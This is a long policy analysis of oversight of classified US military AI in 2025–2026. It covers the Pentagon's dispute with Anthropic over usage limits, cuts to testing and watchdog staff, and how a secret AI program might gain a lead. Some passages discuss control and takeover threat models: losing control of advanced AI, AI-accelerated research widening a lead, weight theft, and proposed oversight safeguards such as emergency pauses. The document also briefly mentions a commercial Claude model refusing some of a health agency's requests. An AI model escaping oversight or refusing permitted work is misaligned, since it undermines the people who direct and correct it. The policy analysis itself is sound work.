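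But in September 2026 Moring and two other inspectors general published a report on the war with Iran that contradicted the administration. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) put the cost at $33.4 billion by 29 June, excluding repairs to bases. It also disclosed that the war had caused strategic shortfalls in munitions, which Hegseth had denied. Goldsmith (2026), in *Inspectors General Live!*, attributes the report mainly to a law that requires one every quarter during long overseas operations. Hegseth could have tried to block it on national security grounds, but he and Moring would then have had to tell Congress. No comparable law requires regular public reports on special access programs, and an inspector general who decides not to review such a program does not have to explain the decision to anyone.

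### Fewer staff and stricter rules for complaints

Inspectors general in cabinet departments also lost an average of 19 percent of their staff between the end of 2024 and July 2026, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). In the first half of fiscal 2026, their offices issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than in the same months of 2020–2024, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general faces a smaller proposed budget cut than most, 6 percent from its 2024 level. That office has a heavy workload, and in November *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities* (Sampson, 2026) reported that the department had just failed its ninth annual financial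 audit in a row.

Hegseth has also changed how the military handles complaints. In a memo of 30 September 2025, he ordered a "credibility assessment" of each complaint within seven days and told officials to track people who repeatedly file frivolous ones, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth orders IG overhaul sparks oversight alarm*. House Oversight Democrats objected that the memo did not specify who would make the assessment. Current and former officials said in Reuters's *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) that wrongdoing could go unreported.

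In October 2026 Hegseth restricted anonymous complaints. Officials will consider them only if they allege fraud, waste or abuse, or contain specific, credible evidence of serious wrongdoing or danger to the public, according to J News Network's *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026). Hegseth said the changes would protect people who report real misconduct and spare commanders baseless claims.

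The new rules could matter most in classified programs. When only a few dozen people have access, signing a complaint may be risky, and need-to-know rules may keep each of them from seeing enough to provide specific evidence. Someone who noticed billions in idle money could still report it anonymously as waste, but a mere suspicion that a program was illegal would be harder to report.

### The intelligence committees in 2026

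The two intelligence committees still have the legal powers they used against the NRO and the CIA. But the majority party decides whether to issue subpoenas, and the administration has not treated the two parties equally. In September 2025 Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, was due to make a classified visit to a spy agency, but the Pentagon cancelled it after a right-wing activist attacked the plan online. The next month, officials briefed Republican senators on the boat attacks without inviting Democrats.

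The Senate's control over appointments has also weakened. In June 2026 a hearing on the next Director of National Intelligence was cancelled while Trump was pressing for a voting bill. Bill Pulte therefore took over as acting director, although his selection had already derailed a vote on surveillance law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill*). Pulte oversaw repeated staff cuts at the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. In late July the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former financial regulator, to replace him (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*).

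## Commercial AI on classified military networks, 2017–2026

Unlike stealth aircraft and spy satellites, the strongest AI models began as products that companies built for ordinary customers. The Pentagon then bought access to them, and secrecy came only when the military put them on classified networks.

### A public program and Project Maven

In 1983 DARPA published a plan for the Strategic Computing Program, its main AI program of the 1980s, partly in response to a Japanese government project on advanced computers. The program spent about $1 billion over ten years, much of it at companies and universities. Its three showpieces were a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle. In 1985 the vehicle followed a kilometer of road near Denver at about 3 kilometers an hour. The program helped advance parallel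 computing but did not produce the intelligent machines DARPA had hoped for. Because the plan was public, computer scientists could criticize it in print, and some warned that nobody could rely on such software in situations its designers had not foreseen.

Project Maven began in April 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its software identifies objects in images and video and points analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon hired Google to help. After Google's role became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the company decided not to renew the contract. The employees had no authority over the program, but they made it a public issue within about a year of its start. The program continued because the Pentagon found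 other suppliers, including Palantir, a data analysis company whose Maven software later included Anthropic's Claude.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites Stanford University researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. The researchers put corporate investment in AI at more than $250 billion in 2024. Companies sometimes offered federal agencies AI products that the agencies had not asked for.

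### Frontier models on secret networks

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. More than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months, according to a Pentagon statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

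On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The eight are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Some sell access to private models, some offer open ones and some mainly provide the computers. The agreements cover both networks for secret data and the Pentagon's most highly classified systems.

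The Pentagon's announcement that it had cleared eight tech firms to deploy their AI gave little idea of what was already running. A spokesperson said some of the companies had contracts while others were still settling the details (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much it was paying.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Anthropic was the only one of the first companies on GenAI.mil whose models had also been on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the expansion "long overdue". She expected the models to help mostly with paperwork at first, and said users would need training against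 automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test the commercial versions of many of these models, but the military keeps secret what it uses them for, what data it gives them, how it adapts them, and how well they do in its tests.

The clearest public description of such an arrangement is in a lawsuit ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the order, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, on other companies' platforms. Before each new version went into use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested it on realistic prompts and compared its answers with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. Deployed models did not change, and Anthropic could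 not read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A safeguard scored prompts for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude Gov but not what the military was asking it to do. University researchers know even less. They can test the public version, but the military one may behave differently, so a study of how often the public model refuses dangerous requests may be a poor guide to Claude Gov. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

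When GAO's auditors chose AI purchases to examine, they found civilian agencies' projects on public websites but had to consult a classified list of more than 200 activities for the Pentagon's. By February 2026 the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI. It must normally include any that are special access programs in its yearly reports to the defense committees, but the law requiring those reports does not cover ordinary classified projects.

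### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and after 18 months of vetting the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work. Military users had looser terms than the public, which allowed them to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

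In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential industries, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

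Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove its products. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

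### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington, largely because Congress had worded the two laws differently.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on military and intelligence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
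| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The official justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that the company had secret access to working models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said to the press.

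The government's behavior also weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she blocked the wider penalties, including the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

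The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) thought the 2018 law did not require a hostile motive. Its definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Judge Gregory Katsas wrote. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users. The company could not access a model already in place, but it would shape the next version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which is not protected speech, rather than for its views on AI regulation.

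Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from nearby words such as "sabotage" that "manipulate" meant deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

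On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth should have heard its side before acting. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

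### Should a supplier set limits?

The Pentagon says that the president and his appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no company should have a veto. Commanders also need software that will work when they use it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company taking on essential military work while keeping control over lawful uses.

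The Pentagon's main example was an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the software might stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop it.

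Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows monitoring of Americans in ways that existing laws do not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two limits would have had little effect on the Pentagon's work at the time, and the dispute was mostly about who would decide on such uses later.

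An "all lawful uses" clause lets the government's lawyers decide which uses are lawful, and they may do so in secret. Justice Department lawyers secretly approved the NSA's warrantless surveillance, parts of which lacked an adequate legal basis. A supplier that had promised to support every lawful use would have had no way of knowing this.

Contract terms are still a poor substitute for public oversight. Anthropic's executives are not accountable to voters, and they could not see whether the military was keeping to the terms. When one of them asked a contractor about an operation, the Pentagon used the question as evidence against the company. The Pentagon could also replace Anthropic with companies that had accepted the Pentagon's wording, and it announced eight of them within ten weeks. However, the public learned more about how the military runs AI models from the dispute's court records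 than from the May announcement.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for "a wartime footing" and an "AI first" fighting force, according to GAO. America's rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and outdated equipment puts soldiers in danger. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth applied the same reasoning to weapons in general: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Slow approval is especially harmful for AI, because a model that takes two years to reach its users will be well behind the commercial versions by then.

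The Pentagon's earlier program for making AI safe and lawful, called Responsible AI, assumed that troops would adopt systems sooner if they had reason to trust them. The January strategy kept the name but added that responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses.

Frequent new models also create more work for testers. A new version of Claude replaces the old one completely, so good results for one do not guarantee good results for the next. Moving faster without losing reliability would take more testing, but the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who oversee testing.

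### Three of ten posts

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the Pentagon's use of AI and its Responsible AI program. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten Responsible AI posts there, including one for an ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told the Government Accountability Office that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was being reorganized.

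Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives more of GAO's findings. Of the 64 tasks assigned to the department in a 2022 plan, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials prioritized other projects, including a guide to generative AI. During that time, four parts of the department had problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter specifying how often it should meet.

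These problems began before the current administration. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the AI office's main policies were still drafts in June 2024, more than two years after the deputy secretary ordered an AI policy. As a result, other parts of the department did not clearly understand the office's role.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the AI office from directly under the deputy secretary to Michael's research and engineering department. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, says this lets it "move much more quickly". But Michael also negotiates with AI companies and promotes the use of their models, a conflict of interest similar to the one the Atomic Energy Commission had.

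GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI project each. Nine had set up bodies to oversee AI or taken steps to do so. But a Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and an Air Force respondent said companies' private models provided too little information about their data or how they worked. The May agreements put private models on classified networks, which makes both problems more pressing. GAO acknowledged that ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common the problems are.

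The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It also accepted a recommendation GAO had made in April, after finding that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI. Without those records, useful contract terms on testing or data rights in one office might never reach another.

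### Fewer weapons testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs a separate office that judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the office did redundant work that the law did not require, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. By January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45.

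GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programs overseen by the Pentagon's testing office fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Staff cuts do not explain the whole decline, since some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. But the remaining staff told GAO they had to cover more weapons, often outside their expertise. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

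The reorganization closed the section that handled emerging technologies and created new ones for cyber and space. It also removed senior civilians whose rank had helped them deal with generals on more equal terms. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". GAO warned that weapons with undocumented faults could reach troops, but it reported no case of this.

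GAO's figures cover all weapons and do not show how many of the missing programs used AI. An AI model that summarizes intelligence or helps plan a raid might never reach the testing office, because it is not a weapon. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs, and whether the office needs more secure rooms to do so.

Independent tests are especially useful in secret programs, where few people can challenge a manager, as the radar tests of stealth aircraft models showed. The Pentagon and its cloud companies test AI models before using them, but these tests are not independent, because the Pentagon is the customer and the companies are the suppliers.

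### What Congress and the public hear

Congress has used its annual defense laws to require some reporting on military AI. The law for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees when it changes its policy on autonomous weapons. The law for 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The law for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess its AI models. The two reporting requirements concern weapons, so they would not reveal how analysts use a chatbot to study intercepted messages or choose people to watch.

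The 2027 bill was still unfinished in early December 2026. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

More reporting requirements may not produce much more oversight. The number of reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Michael says officials now use AI to draft them, and a report that once took 200 hours of staff time now takes five. This could help the Pentagon meet its deadlines. The testing office, for example, had 60 days to tell Congress how its reorganization had affected its work, and still had not done so in May 2026. But a report drafted from the Pentagon's own papers will repeat any mistakes in them, and committee staff still need time and access to check it.

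In 2024, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union criticized the government for exempting national security systems from many of the AI rules that other agencies had to follow. They wanted national security agencies to disclose more about their systems and an independent body to examine them, and suggested the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs. In January 2025, Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to open new investigations.

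The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of this secret. For example, an enemy that knew which vehicles a targeting model tends to miss could disguise its other vehicles as those. That risk is a much weaker reason to hide the general purposes of 378 projects, or whether each has passed an independent test.

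## Whether a classified AI program could pull ahead

The Pentagon keeps its use of AI secret, but it buys its models from companies that sell similar ones to the public. Earlier secret programs got years ahead because the government was the only serious buyer, spent far more than anyone else, controlled scarce equipment, employed the people who could do the work, or cared about a problem that few outsiders were studying. As of December 2026, hardly any of these conditions hold for AI. But a government could change some of them, and it could also get ahead without training a frontier model itself.

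### Buyers, money, chips and people

Spy satellites stayed far ahead of commercial ones partly because few companies would have paid for pictures of Soviet airfields. AI has many buyers outside government. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. But the armed forces are the only serious buyer for some specialized systems, such as software that finds camouflaged missile launchers in radar images, and in those areas a classified program could still hold a long lead in deployed systems.

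Companies also spend more on AI than the Pentagon does. They invested more than $250 billion in 2024, over four times the Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for fiscal 2027, which Collier reports covers joint command networks as well as AI. The comparison is rough because the corporate figure includes takeovers and comes from an earlier year.

Companies own most of the equipment too. In Epoch AI's data on large AI clusters, companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in early 2025. SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has the capacity of more than a million H100 chips. El Capitan, the supercomputer on which Livermore runs secret simulations of nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 chips of roughly similar power. Even if Livermore stopped its weapons work, El Capitan would need about two months to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Colossus 2 could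 perform in less than three days.

The government could try to make chips scarce for everyone else, as it did with graphite in 1942. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Read literally, the act might let the government take so many chips that no company could train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts, and the government could hardly do it in secret.

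Few people can advance the frontier of AI, and most of them work for companies. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret program without anyone noticing. In 1942, a halt in publication alerted Georgy Flerov to the American atomic bomb project. A similar halt would be harder to spot today because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, but colleagues would still notice who had left.

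Several earlier classified programs kept their leads because outsiders had little interest in the problem, as with ciphers before the 1970s. By contrast, companies in several countries were already competing to build general-purpose AI before the armed forces became major customers.

### Training a model in secret

Barnett estimates that a government may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train its own frontier model. According to Epoch AI, the first Colossus site had about 200,000 chips in March 2025, which cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion and use as much power as about 125,000 homes. A secret budget could cover that, since the National Reconnaissance Office once accumulated a similar sum without anyone keeping track of the total.

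Matching the largest companies would be much harder. A copy of Colossus 2 built with the same chips would cost about $40 billion, which is more than two-thirds of the Pentagon's request and about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Newer chips would reduce cost and power use, but companies can buy those too.

A large site is also hard to hide. Foreign intelligence agencies can study satellite images of it, as Epoch AI does for Chinese data centers, and builders and power companies would know about it. Spreading the training over many small sites would make it less visible, but this is technically difficult.

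The government could more easily hide a site's purpose, as it did with CORONA's launches. It could claim that a military data center stored intelligence files, or rent part of a commercial site under another name. Barnett points out that governments may keep inspectors out of military data centers whether or not they are training models there. Patell and Guest (2026) conclude in *Demonstrating Restraint* that proving the United States had no secret AI models might require tracking large amounts of its computing power.

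A secret training program is therefore feasible, but it would probably start behind the companies and have to catch up with them.

### Adapting commercial models with secret data

Adapting a model that a company has already trained is much cheaper than training a new one. Barnett notes that a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. The armed forces can then give the model intercepted messages, satellite pictures or records of past operations that no company has. This could put them well ahead on tasks that depend on such data. The lead could last as long as the data stayed secret, because a rival with an equally good model would still lack that data.

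A military that adapts a company's AI model for specialized use would not gain a lead in general ability. When the company releases a better model, the military has to adapt that one too, or its specialized system may end up worse at most tasks than what the public can use.

Outsiders can barely study this kind of work. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that governments have strategic reasons to hide their tasks, data and tests, while companies have commercial reasons to say little about failures. They screened almost 80,000 papers published since 2018 and identified only 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy, which they define to include the use of force. They suggest letting outsiders test models on invented scenarios. Such tests could reveal general weaknesses, but not ones that appear only with the secret data.

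### Getting unreleased models first

The government now sees some finished AI models before companies release them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests them under agreements that date from the Biden administration and the Trump administration has renegotiated, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Companies have agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the tests of models' hacking ability and the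 threshold for coverage are classified. The framework is supposed to name "trusted partners" that get early access to models, but the public does not know who they are.

A government could probably get ahead most quickly through early access to a company's unreleased model, because it would not have to build anything. The lead would normally end when the company released the model. No reliable public estimate shows how many months ahead unreleased models are. Even a few months could matter, since Parekh puts American models only three to six months ahead of Chinese ones. If the government had a model six months before its release, it would be nine to twelve months ahead of the best public Chinese models, though Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

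The arrangement also gives the NSA a conflict of interest. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it can exploit the unknown software flaws a model finds until somebody fixes them. It had a similar conflict over the key length of DES. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the agency is judging a model by its danger to the public or by its value for spying.

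### Secret algorithms

A program with much better methods could match its rivals with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If *r* is the yearly factor and a program's methods are *t* years ahead, it needs 1/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> as many chips as its rivals. The table shows how many it would need to match a rival with a million chips.

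| Lead in methods | If needs fall 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 577,000 | 316,000 | 129,000 |
| 1 year | 333,000 | 100,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 years | 111,000 | 10,000 | 280 |

At the fastest rate, a program one year ahead in its methods could use 17,000 chips to match one of the world's largest sites. Those chips would draw about 25 megawatts, which is far easier to hide than a gigawatt, so secret methods are the most plausible way for a small program to beat a large one.

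A classified program would find it very hard to get a year ahead. It would have to discover by itself everything the rest of the world would find in the next year, with fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments, and it would have to do this every year to stay ahead. The estimates vary too much to show which column is closest to the truth.

Outside researchers might find a classified program's methods independently, as Diffie and Hellman did with GCHQ's key exchange. AI companies all want cheaper training, so most secret improvements would probably give only a short lead. There could be exceptions, like the last step in GCHQ's attack on Soliloquy.

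Researchers also take what they know to new jobs, as Gernot Zippe did after working on Soviet centrifuges. An AI researcher may have to remember much less than he did. Security clearances and secrecy agreements would discourage researchers from sharing secrets, but they did not stop Klaus Fuchs from spying.

A spy could also steal the finished model. According to Barnett, the weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use Fuchs's information, but a government that stole a model's weights could run the model on a few chips almost immediately. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

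A classified program could provide that protection. It would also prevent foreign developers from training their own models on the answers its model gives, as Chinese companies have done with American commercial models. Secrecy would therefore probably protect a finished model longer than the ideas behind it.

### If AI does the research

AI that could do AI research would weaken some of these objections. A secret program would need fewer well-known scientists, and it would not lose copies of a model to other employers. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030 if AI begins to speed up AI research, but they also consider a slowdown plausible. Patell and Guest note that a small American lead might grow into a much larger one.

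Suppose a secret program is three months ahead of its rivals when it builds a system that doubles its research speed. The rivals build a similar system three months later. By then the program has done work that would have taken six months at the old pace, so its advantage in ability has doubled. But its lead in time is still three months, because the rivals are now moving just as fast along the same path.

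The lead in time can grow only if something else holds the rivals back. They might have fewer chips to run AI researchers on, or they might have depended on research that the leader used to publish and now keeps secret. Even a fixed three-month lead could be dangerous if the gap in ability became large enough, for example if the leader could break into all of a rival's military networks before the rival could respond.

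Companies are more likely than a government laboratory to build such a system first, because they have the chips and the researchers. A government that wanted to keep it secret would need their cooperation or control over them.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In its 2024 report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Such a program would have to take over work that several companies were already doing, whereas no company was building an atomic bomb to sell when the Manhattan Project began in 1942. The AI program's existence therefore could not stay secret for long, although its methods might.

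In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider what would happen if the US government raced to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. They expect such a project to reduce misuse by terrorists and criminals, because fewer people could access the models. But they rate as high the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and losing control of the AI. These ratings are judgements, and both researchers work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction and wants governments to be able to halt its development.

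Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but proposes safety features for one:

- Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones.
- Staff could raise concerns through a representative, to protect their anonymity.
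- Both leaders and technical staff could start an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a case that it was safe before moving to each new stage.
- Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse major steps, such as training a new model.
- A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

The other proposals are a division to follow foreign AI programs, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on research done by AI. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a government message system that in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

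A separate risk team might have helped the A-12 aircraft program, whose managers ignored cost estimates they did not like. The board is less reassuring because experts who joined a race to build advanced AI might be as biased toward expansion as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was. The board would also be part of the project's leadership, so Congress would still need independent staff with access to the project.

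### Making private AI research secret

A national project would keep its lead for longer if the government could also silence private researchers who made the same discoveries. The *Progressive* case left it unclear whether a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act could do this. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic research and probably the algorithms behind AI models. They think it probably would not protect the weights, and might protect commercial research less than academic work.

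A judge might therefore let the government block the release of a finished model but not a paper explaining how to train one. Mark and Scher think courts would be more likely to accept licensing of AI models than classification of research, because licensing can include procedures that protect developers. Their main worry about licensing is that agencies make rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

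Classifying research could also discourage the country's own AI companies from doing it, as secrecy orders during the Second World War seem to have discouraged inventors.

### Rules for AI weapons programs

Patell and Guest have a narrower proposal for weapons that the United States might develop with the help of very capable AI. They want the Pentagon to stop giving waived status to programs for these weapons, so that it would have to include the programs in its normal reports to the defense committees. Congress could also forbid these waivers by law.

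They mainly want to reassure other countries that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten those countries' survival. They admit that the change could have the opposite effect by suggesting that such weapons were close. The change would also not cover ordinary classified projects.

Covert action has a similar gap. If the president tells only the Gang of Eight about an operation, the other members of the intelligence committees may have to wait 180 days for the full details. The president can then extend the restriction by stating that extraordinary circumstances continue. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could abolish this extension.

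Committees that received more information would also need people who could understand it. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) offered oversight bodies tools, training and expertise for examining AI in national security. This could help staff who know little about AI, but they would also need independent advice, because OpenAI supplies the Pentagon.

### Would the White House accord's auditors see classified work?

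On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do, keep strong internal controls, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no announced means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

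In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the concern is reasonable. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or ask its auditor to examine only the safest parts of its work.

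The auditors will probably not see classified work. None of the commitments with dates mentions it, although four of the six companies had agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Only the government can grant an auditor a security clearance and a need-to-know, so a contract with OpenAI or Google is not enough.

The companies may not be able to show auditors much. An auditor could check how Anthropic trained and tested Claude Gov, but Anthropic could not see how the military used it.

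The officials supervising the accord also have reasons to want AI in use quickly. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies, and his agencies use AI. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, already has a similar conflict of interest at the Pentagon.
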